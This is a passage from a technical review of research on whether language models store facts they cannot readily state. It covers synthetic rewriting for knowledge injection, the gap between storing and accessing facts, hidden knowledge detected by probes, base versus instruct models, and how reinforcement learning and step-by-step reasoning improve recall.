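A later experiment avoids both problems. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, replaced EntiGraph's two steps with seven fixed prompts, which ask a language model to turn a text into:

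- an explanation of its key concepts
- a mind map
- a list of implications
- demanding questions with answers
- a case study
- a discussion between two readers
- a teacher's explanation

They took 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, rewrote each passage up to 3,200 times and then trained on the results, without any text from a stronger model. With 27 rewrites per passage, it correctly answered 70.7% of 974 open questions without being given the passages. The table shows the results with 120 million tokens of each kind of text.

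| Training text for Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3 |
| SEAL | 74.2 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 |
| Questions and answers | 89.6 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 |
| SPA | 91.3 |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4 |

Without any instruction tuning, the base model answered open questions about as well from memory as it did when given the passage. This is strong evidence against the claim that facts surface only after instruction tuning. It is weaker evidence about new facts, because these Wikipedia articles were probably in the model's pre-training data, and some of the later training may have strengthened facts it had already partly learned.

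The scoring also mattered because base models often answer a question and then generate more questions. When asked by what year Chrysler had ended its full-sized luxury model, one model correctly wrote "1981" and then added a question and answer about the oil crisis. The AI judge marked the whole response wrong but accepted the first paragraph on its own. Tang and colleagues therefore graded only the first paragraph. Otherwise, some of the gap between base and tuned models would have come from base models continuing after they had answered.

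One of the seven prompts produces questions and answers, which might have served as a kind of instruction tuning. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each prompt's output, using 22 million tokens each. The model trained on questions and answers scored 84.7%, compared with 85.5% for lists of implications and 83.6% for case studies. Training on all seven together gave 87.7%. The base model could therefore reach a high score without questions in its training text.

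SEAL's low score shows that a large amount of text is not enough. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to write text that raises the test score. It did better than SPA when there was little text, but its output became repetitive. A standard compression program shrank a sample of SEAL's text by a factor of 19, compared with a factor of 4 for SPA's.

Active Reading, from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2026), is more varied. As Tang and colleagues describe it, a model first invents study strategies for each document, such as paraphrasing or drawing analogies, and then applies them. They note that models with about 8 billion weights trained this way answered a set of short factual questions more accurately than models with the source text in the prompt. In their own SQuAD test, Active Reading scored only one point below SPA, a difference that could easily be due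 to chance. On QuALITY, with the same generator, it scored 51.8% and SPA 57.0%. They examined five of the articles and found that some of the invented strategies did not improve a model.

SPA and EntiGraph had closer scores. EntiGraph's published QuALITY score is 56.2%, but when Tang and colleagues trained a model on EntiGraph's text with the original code, it scored 54.5%. SPA's text gave 56.6% with the same code. So a simple set of prompts can match a more elaborate method, though the two texts came from different generators.

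Plain paraphrases did much better on SQuAD than on QuALITY. SQuAD's answers are phrases from short passages, while QuALITY's questions cover whole stories and often ask for an interpretation. Paraphrasing may be enough when the passage states the answer, and text about connections may help mainly when it does not.

Training on 455 million tokens of SPA text based on QuALITY lowered the model's MMLU score from 62.3% to 56.0%. Training on EntiGraph text instead lowered it to 55.8%. Tang and colleagues had left out the ordinary web text that normally limits such losses.

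### When the model can already answer questions

Another test is to start from a tuned model. If a base model trained on documents fails to answer questions about them only because it has not learned how to answer, an instruct model trained on the same documents should do well. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, after its knowledge cutoff, and tested it with four questions per article.

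Two training passes over the plain articles improved the answers only modestly. Adding paraphrases helped more, and accuracy kept rising with the number of versions, up to 40 per article. Rewrites in several styles, from simple enough for a toddler to terse and difficult, did about as well as paraphrases from a single prompt. When the training mixture also included questions and answers, the model came within a few points of the score it got when the correct article was in the prompt.

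Lack of instruction tuning cannot explain the weak result from plain articles. But two passes may have been too few to store the facts, and each added version also meant more training, so this experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of repetition.

### Questions inside the corpus

Some methods, including Instruction Pre-Training, Knowledge-Instruct and FineInstructions (2026), put questions or instructions directly into the pre-training text. In Instruction Pre-Training, a specialised model writes tasks and answers based on each document. Abonizio and colleagues found this method no better than training on the plain articles. However, their articles were so long that they could give the specialised model only one example to follow, and the method had worked best with several.

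Continued pre-training on question-form text resembles instruction tuning. Suppose a corpus contains the line "Who edited *Oppenheimer*? Jennifer Lame." Next-word training on that line differs from instruction tuning mainly in that the loss also covers the words of the question. The model therefore practises answering questions during pre-training, much as it does in mixed training. If later instruction tuning adds little, the reason may be that the model has already had this practice, so the result doesn't show whether plain documents would have been enough.

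Generated questions can also inflate scores. A language model asked to write questions about an article tends to pick its most prominent facts, and the person or model writing the test may pick the same ones. Suppose half of the test questions closely match questions in the training text. If the model correctly answers 90% of those and 40% of the rest, it scores 65%, even though it can extract just 40% of the facts it has seen only in documents. Removing exact duplicates would not solve this, because a reworded question can have the same answer.

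Abonizio and colleagues suspected this in their own experiment, because GPT-4o had written both the test questions and some of the training questions. When GPT-4o wrote the training text, training on questions alone worked better than training on the other rewrites, and leaving the questions out of the mixture caused a large drop in performance. The drop was smaller when Llama-2 wrote the training text. That fits their suspicion, though GPT-4o may simply write better questions.

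A cleaner test is to hold out facts, as Bhushan and colleagues did with chapters of an IBM manual. The problem is less likely to affect SPA's results, because crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD test questions and training on text without questions worked almost as well.

Question-form text can even create new format problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026) describes adding answers from a search system to the pre-training of a large Russian and English model. Answers about people's ages usually included their dates of birth. When the prompt contained a solved example giving Pushkin's year of birth, the model answered a question about Lermontov's age with "1814", the year he was born. When the examples contained no dates, it correctly answered 26. The model had stored the relevant facts, but the repeated format had made it too sensitive to the example. After the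 team reworded the questions and answers and placed them in varied contexts, the problem disappeared in the cases it tested.

### How later training affects earlier facts

Developers who update a model repeatedly also need it to retain earlier facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another. One was that "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." In one condition, the model trained on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

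The test required the model to use a fact as well as repeat it. One question was whether a container made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict scoring required the right conclusion, while lenient scoring also accepted a correct statement of the fact. When a model learned a single fact from repeated statements, its lenient score was 26 to 28 points above its strict score. When it learned from varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Much longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the model's ability to use the fact, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

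Once training had covered all twenty facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts under strict scoring, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, varying the two stages separately. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact, averaged over 24 different facts.

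| Training on the original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The form of the later training made a difference of almost 38 points, while the form of the original training made no clear difference. Varied text about one fact can therefore help a model keep using another. But the varied examples included questions and answers, which also gave the model regular practice in answering. The experiment does not separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the variety.

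A model that could no longer answer questions about a fact had not necessarily lost it. The researchers found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the sentence stating that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Some trace of the fact remained in the weights, although this is weaker evidence of storage than a correct answer would be. As in the experiment by Dang and colleagues, later training seems to have blocked access to facts without fully erasing them.

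### Pages that never reached the corpus

Rewriting can help only with documents that a developer has collected. The Alice AI Team noticed a possible gap in its training corpus when a small model with web search beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. The team retrieved useful pages for the questions and confirmed that training on them improved the scores. Only 35% of these pages were in the final corpus. Filters had removed another 24%, and 41% had never been in the raw collection.

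When a page is missing, other pages may still state the same fact. But for some of the wrong answers, the model had probably stored little or nothing that instruction tuning could surface. The team doubled the size of the raw collection and built new filters to keep more factual pages.

They also tested rewriting in short runs of continued pre-training on encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to a test. A model trained repeatedly on the original pages scored 59.5%. The table shows how other mixtures compared.

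| Training text | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | +0.1 |
| Rewrites | +2.3 |
| Original pages, questions and answers | +3.2 |
| Original pages and rewrites | +4.6 |
| Original pages, rewrites, questions and answers | +6.9 |

Variety helped here too, but far less than in the SQuAD experiment, and the original pages remained useful. At first, the gains did not carry over to much longer training on a larger corpus. The Alice AI Team attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the text. More passes over the data did not solve the problem. The team then extended rewriting to about 30% of its factual web pages. Together with other improvements to the corpus, this raised the score on a harder factual test by about 5 points in a long training run.

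## How much finished models know but fail to say

Researchers outside Google and OpenAI can't choose the documents that Gemini or GPT-5 trains on or change the order of training, so they can only question the finished models. This makes it harder to find the cause of a wrong answer, but the models are far larger than those in the controlled experiments, and the facts are real.

A model can score low because it lacks a fact or because it cannot retrieve it, and the score alone doesn't show which. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested 34 models on questions that have a list as the answer, such as which awards a *John Wick* film was nominated for. Without extended reasoning, the best model scored below 37%, and every model did much better with the source page in the prompt. They conclude that retrieval from the weights is the main bottleneck. But this comparison, like Mousavi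 and colleagues' test with articles in the prompt, cannot separate the two causes.

### Missing facts and unreachable facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes a more direct test of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test storage, the researchers gave each model the start of the article, up to the words "along with bassist", and had it continue. Chat models sometimes continue a text in another reasonable way, so a second version replaced the last sentence with a direct question. To test extraction, the researchers asked four questions without the passage. The answer to two of them, which were worded differently, was the bassist, and the answer to the other two was the band.

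Each model responded eight times to each storage task and question, and passed if more than half of its gradable responses were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage task, and as accessible only if the model passed all four questions. The table gives results, in per cent, for responses without step-by-step reasoning. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Facts stored | Facts stored and accessible | Accessible share of stored facts |
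|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 69 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 65 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 74 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to give 26% to 34% of them directly. Models this strong failed to recall stored facts much more often than they lacked the facts. Reasoning before answering recovered many of the facts they had failed to give directly.

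In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to store fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the share it stored but could not give directly rose from 13% to 40%. These access failures made up about 14% of the smallest model's errors and 63% of the largest model's. The researchers conclude that scaling up a model does not necessarily improve its access to what it stores.

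The last column of the table suggests that larger models can retrieve a greater share of the facts they store. The largest Gemma model could give 47% of its stored facts, and the smallest only 6%. Larger models have more access failures mainly because they store more facts. The comparison may understate how much retrieval improves with size, since the few facts that the smallest model stores are presumably among the easiest.

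The gap also depends on the scoring, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to show that it stores a fact but all four questions to show that it can access it. GPT-5 passed both questions about the later-named item, such as the bassist, for 82.9% of its stored facts. If only those questions counted, its access failures would fall from 35% of stored facts to 17%. The 17% figure is a fairer comparison with the experiments on films and biographies, which did not ask models to work backwards from an answer to its subject.

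### Could the context give the answer away?

A model might complete the passage about Love and Money without having stored the fact. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini-2.5-Pro select only answers that were hard to guess from the preceding text, and the answer never appeared earlier in the passage. Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the passages, which is some evidence that the selection worked, because even a small model should have completed more if the answers were easy to guess.

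That is less reassuring about large models, which can combine the passage with other knowledge. A model that knows a lot about Glasgow bands might infer who the bassist was from the other three musicians. The researchers also tried a much stricter threshold, which in effect required all eight responses to be right, and the strongest models still counted as storing nearly everything. This makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation but does not rule out confident inferences. Articles about events after a model's training ended would be a better control, because any success on them would have to come from guessing or inference.

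Even when the fact is in the weights, completing the passage does not show that the model has connected it with the band's name, because the passage supplies other clues, as Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies did. For some facts, the model may never have formed that connection. The title's image of a lost key may therefore mislead, since it suggests that the fact is intact and needs only better retrieval.

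The wording of the questions seems to matter much less than the missing passage. The researchers compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues' staged models, where the main problem seemed to be losing the rest of the biography.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

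Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were harder to retrieve. Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly give 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but 63.3% of those from the least visited. The researchers conclude that popularity affects access more than storage.

Rarity reduced access more than storage in percentage points, but storage was so close to 100% that a large gap was hardly possible. Storage failures were 11 times as common for rare facts as for popular ones, while access failures among stored facts were only about 2.4 times as common. A safer conclusion is that most of the model's errors on rare facts were access failures. Popular facts are probably easier to access because their subjects appear in many differently worded texts, which made facts extractable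 in the biography experiments. However, page views are only a rough guide to how often the training data mentions a fact.

The direction of a question also affects whether a model can recall a fact. Earlier work found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 could answer reversed questions, such as naming a band from its bassist, for 74% of its stored facts, compared with 82.9% for direct questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. The gap remained when the researchers included all facts, not just stored ones. They needed this check because the storage tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions, which favours those questions when only stored facts count.

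When the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. The researchers infer that the models have stored the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a multiple-choice question that asks for the band lists four bands, so the model can check whether Paterson was the bassist of each, which uses the connection in its original direction. The result shows that models can recognise the answer, but it is weak evidence that they have stored a reverse connection.

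### Knowledge that never reaches the output

A model may also store information that does not show up in its answers at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, they pair every right answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. Given a method $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

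$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An external scorer can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal scorer can also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal scorer ranks answers better than any external scorer by a statistically significant margin.

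Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scorers. Two used the probability of the answer, one with an adjustment for length and one without. For the third, they asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability that it would reply "True". Their internal scorer was a linear probe that estimated from the model's activations whether an answer was correct.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Two answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma-2 9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, and its answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

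The full experiment used the instruct versions of Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe did better than the best external scorer for every model and type of fact, by an average of 40%. This is a relative difference in ranking scores, not the share of facts that the models knew but failed to say. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, largely because asking Llama to check its answers already worked well.

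For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples contained it. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The models' normal way of generating answers therefore failed to produce many of the right answers that the probe could recognise.

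The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, while the external scorers had no training. The training questions concerned other facts, so the probe could not have learned the test answers, but it may have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like. The definition also requires the internal scorer to beat every possible external scorer, but the researchers tried only three. A trained combination of output probabilities might close some of the gap.

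With those reservations, the experiment is good evidence that a model's weights can hold more about a fact than its answers reveal. It also shows that instruction tuning does not bring out everything, since all three models were already instruction-tuned. Without a comparison with the base models, it cannot show whether tuning reduced or increased the hidden knowledge.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier measure that is easier to compute but harder to trust. It checks whether the right answer is among the tokens to which a model gives the highest probability. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3 8B's top token matched the answer 17.2% of the time, and one of its top five matched 57.9% of the time. Tao and colleagues take the difference as a sign of stored knowledge that the model fails to express, but good guesses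 also rank near the top. For example, a model that has learned only the names of Washington state's larger cities could easily have Olympia in its top five when asked for the capital.

The matching rule makes this worse, because a token counted as a match if it shared just three consecutive characters with the answer. With the top 100 tokens, Llama-3 8B scored 90.5% on the best-known subjects and 87.1% on the least known. A measure of stored facts should probably fall more than that for obscure subjects.

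### Base models against their instruct versions

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, which describes an entry to a 2026 competition, reports that a base model was better at giving facts than instruct models from the same family. If instruction tuning makes facts accessible, the instruct models should generally do better. The task was to supply facts such as the area of a lake, the winners of an award or the city where someone died, using a model with at most 32 billion weights and no retrieval or fine-tuning. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 out of 1, while the researchers' best system built around the instruct models scored 0.568.

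Those systems differed in more than their weights. The base model continued a short list of completed examples, and the researchers sampled 64 to 256 continuations and kept the answers that recurred. The instruct model received questions with hints on how to approach them, then checked its own candidate answers. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers also ran four pairs of models through the base model's system. The base version was ahead by 0.085 for both sizes of Gemma 3 and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, while the two versions of Gemma 2 27B tied. How much a model loses in instruction tuning, if anything, therefore depends on how the developer tunes it. The system may also favor base models because it relies on text completion.

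Part of the score depends on how readily a model leaves an answer blank. Nearly a fifth of the test items had no answer, for example because the person was still alive. On those items, a blank scored full marks and any guess scored zero, so a model that guessed too often would lose points even if it hadn't lost any facts. This can't explain why the base model's system led by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on seating capacities, which always have an answer. It led by only 0.012 on which countries share a border, where both systems scored about 95%.

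The researchers suspect that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot some facts. They sampled 8 to 12 answers about the area of each place. The base version of Gemma 3 27B gave the right answer at least once for 95% of places, and the instruct version did so for 69%. But a dozen samples are too few to establish that a fact is gone. In the experiment by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, a probe could pick out right answers that had not appeared in 1,000 samples.

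Other comparisons favour instruct models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about real-world statistical distributions. In every family, the instruct version did at least as well overall as the base version. On several tasks, tuning raised the score from zero, which may reflect the form of the answers more than a difference in knowledge.

Tuning can also change how a model uses its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. Post-training changed how much models relied on memory versus the prompt, but not consistently across model families. The wording of the question also affected this balance. The same few-shot examples might therefore help a base model more than its instruct version, or the reverse, even if both have stored the same facts.

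Allowing a model to answer "unsure" can also lower its measured accuracy. Tao and colleagues allowed this answer in their prompts, then blocked it and tested the models again. On the best-known DBpedia subjects, Llama-3 70B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some of the new right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the weights were the same in both tests. An equally large difference between a base model and its instruct version could therefore come from a change in willingness to guess rather than a gain or loss of knowledge.

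### Losses and gains question by question

A model's average score can stay the same when it loses some facts, if it gains as many others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models' answers to each question before and after training. It covers almost 30 combinations of model and training and uses 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. A question counts as lost if the model answered it correctly only before training, and as gained if only afterwards.

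Guessing produces such changes as well, so the researchers subtract an estimate of them. If accuracy is $\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}$ before training and $\bar{a}_{\text{post}}$ afterwards, on questions with $k$ options, the estimated share of questions lost by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}_{\text{post}})$$

The first factor estimates how many questions the model originally got right by guessing, and the second is the overall error rate after training. The table gives the adjusted results for instruction tuning, as a percentage of all questions in each group.

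| Question group | Llama-3.1 8B, lost | Llama-3.1 8B, gained | Qwen2.5 7B, lost | Qwen2.5 7B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Maths | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| All groups | 10.8 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 11.0 |

In the liberal arts group, which covers subjects such as history, geography and law, losses and gains from tuning nearly cancelled out. This group is a better guide to factual knowledge than the "Knowledge" and "Culture" groups, whose results make tuning seem to improve maths at the expense of facts. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, and "Culture" consists of only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films.

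The correction for guessing also seems too small. It assumes that questions the model guessed before training are no more likely than others to be answered wrongly afterwards, but a model will often have to guess the same questions again. A model that knows 46.7% of the answers to a four-option test, both before and after training, and guesses the rest will score about 60% each time. By chance alone, about 10% of its answers will change from right to wrong, and another 10% from wrong to right. The formula subtracts only 5.3 points, which leaves 4.7 points of apparent forgetting in a model that has forgotten nothing. Guessing could explain much of the loss in the table, though not the largest figures.

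The prompts also differed. Base models saw solved examples, while instruct models were told to reason step by step and finish with a letter. On MMLU, the source of many of the factual questions, the base models did not reason first, so some of the gains may come from the reasoning. Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may still have the knowledge needed for a question it no longer answers correctly, and that a gain often reflects better access to old knowledge. For instance, some models specialised in code appeared to forget a great deal when questioned through a chat template, because they put their answers inside program code. They appeared to forget much less when given few-shot prompts.

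### Facts of unknown origin

Harmon and colleagues also tested models after continued pre-training, but only on general benchmarks. Compared with the general Qwen2.5 7B base model, the version with further training on mathematics lost 20.0% of the liberal arts questions and gained 1.6%. The version trained on code lost 7.0% and gained 2.2%. Instruction tuning of the code model did not make up for this loss, since the model lost another 9.6% and gained 6.4%. These figures measure the side effects of continued pre-training on older knowledge, not whether the models could answer questions about facts in the new documents.

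None of these comparisons isolates facts that a model learned in continued pre-training. The Wikipedia facts may have appeared in the training data many times, in different words and sometimes as questions with answers. Instruction tuning may have repeated some of them, and the developers of the largest models do not publish enough about their data for anyone to check. So a storage rate of 95% to 98% for such facts is a poor guide to how much a model would store from a company manual after a few passes. Gemini-3-Pro's results on rarely visited pages are probably closer to that case, but even those pages had been public long enough for other websites to repeat their contents.

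## Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning as ways to reach stored facts

Instruction tuning shows a model the right answers, so the model may learn something from them. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because it rewards only answers the model produces itself. Rewarding correct answers about some facts does not teach the model the content of other facts that researchers hold out. If the model improves on the held-out facts, it must therefore have gained better access to what its weights already store, unless it has only become better at guessing or at phrasing its answers.

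### Rewards instead of answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, and a program or another model checks them against a reference. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Most of the experiments below use a version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares the reward $R_i$ for each answer with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

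$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of five answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The right answer then has an $A_i$ of 2, and the others have −0.5. If all five are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Instruction tuning, in contrast, supplies the right answer even if the model would never have produced it.

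### Recall without written reasoning

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three instruct models to answer one-step factual questions briefly, without writing out any reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions, including 310 of the 3,610 from Natural Questions. The table gives percentage accuracy. In rejection tuning, the model repeatedly generates answers and then trains on the correct ones.

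| Test and model | Before | SFT | Rejection tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| Natural Questions, OLMo-2 7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 63.5 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| TriviaQA, OLMo-2 7B | 54.9 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
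| PopQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 23.5 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| PopQA, OLMo-2 7B | 21.1 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 17.0 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 22.3 |

Reinforcement learning did best in every row. It also raised the score of a 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%. All these models had already been through instruction tuning, but many facts had evidently remained hard to reach. The advantage over SFT depends on the test. On PopQA, SFT achieved 73% to 96% of the gain from reinforcement learning, so it can also improve answers about held-out facts. Neither method clearly helped on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions on which the models started below 6%.

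Some of the improvement may come from how the models phrased their answers. Another language model acted as judge, both deciding which answers earned a reward in training and scoring the test. Human annotators checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer they rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 of the earlier answers and 5 of the later ones. In this sample, accuracy rose from 45% to 59% according to the judge and from 56% to 64% according to the annotators. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but it suggests that the scores in the table overstate the gain in recall.

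### One right answer in a hundred

Yang and colleagues tested whether the untrained models could already produce the trained models' new answers. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and counted it as solved if at least one was right. With one or two answers per question, the trained models often solved as many questions as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. At 256 answers, the gap was much smaller and the untrained models could usually produce the same facts, which suggests that training had mainly made rare correct answers common.

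If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model gets a fact right once in 100 attempts on average, the chance of at least one correct answer is 63% with 100 attempts and 92% with 256. In a test that takes only one answer, the fact would usually appear to be missing.

A model can also occasionally guess a fact it does not store. If it guesses a singer's record label evenly among 1,000 labels, it has a 10% chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 attempts and a 23% chance in 256. If there are only 100 plausible labels, it will be right once in 100 attempts on average, as often as the model with the weakly stored fact, so no number of samples can distinguish the two.

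Training on other facts can distinguish a model that is guessing from one that stores the tested facts but rarely states them. On 1,000 held-out questions, each with 100 equally plausible answers, the guessing model will still get only about 10 right after training, because it can't learn from other facts which answers to prefer. The model that stores the facts might get several hundred right.

With real questions, some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a model can learn to make better guesses. Questions with many possible answers limit this problem, so for *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues chose hard-to-guess facts, such as record labels. When they sampled 1,000 answers per question, at least one was right for 44% of the questions, about twice the share that their models normally answered correctly. They caution that some of these correct answers may still have been guesses.

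Another safeguard is to require several right answers. A model guessing among 1,000 labels has a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts, but only about a 0.03% chance of being right three or more times. When Yang and colleagues compared groups of training questions, they left out those with one or two right answers in 128 because these could be noise. But their curves for up to 256 answers count even a single lucky guess. Questions about events after the models' training data ends would be a useful control here too.

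Failing to sample a right answer does not prove that a model lacks the fact either. A model that answers correctly at a rate of once in 200 attempts has a 53% chance of never doing so in 128. Among held-out questions that the models had got wrong, reinforcement learning fixed 6% to 13% of those with no right answers in 128 samples and about 52% of those with 9 to 16. This pattern would be expected if training makes weakly accessible facts easier to retrieve, although better guessing could explain some of it.

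The most useful training questions were ones the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these alone achieved 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 31% for an equally large set of questions the model usually got right. In instruction tuning, unknown facts had been the most harmful. This difference probably arises because instruction tuning trains the model on the reference answer, while reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer only after the model produces it. Yang and colleagues made eight passes over the questions and sampled five answers per question each time, so the model had 40 chances to produce each answer.

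### Reasoning with the same weights

A model uses the same weights whether it writes out its reasoning or answers immediately, so if reasoning leads it to a right answer that it otherwise misses, it cannot have learned the fact in between. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions, such as what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, needed no chain of deductions.

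With reasoning, the models answered more of the questions correctly at least once, for any number of samples up to 100. This advantage often grew with more samples, whereas the advantage from reinforcement learning without reasoning shrank. So reasoning seems to help models recall some facts that they almost never state when answering directly.

To find out why reasoning helps, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a verified set of SimpleQA questions, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the scores were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. A single "Let me think." helped less than the long filler, so the model apparently used the extra tokens for computation that does not appear in the text. But the benefit stopped growing beyond a certain length, and over many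 samples the filler never fully matched real reasoning.

The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong person without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list of other kings, without the statement that identified the tenth. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts can evidently make a stored fact easier to reach, perhaps because the prompt then looks more like the text in which the model learned it.

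This can also go wrong, because the model may invent the related facts. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the gap. But a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

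*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives better evidence linking reasoning to stored facts. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had apparently not stored. In the strongest models, which store nearly all the tested facts, reasoning reduced the share they stored but could not give from 26–34% to 11–12%. The models' answers also became more consistent, which would be surprising if reasoning helped only by producing more varied guesses.

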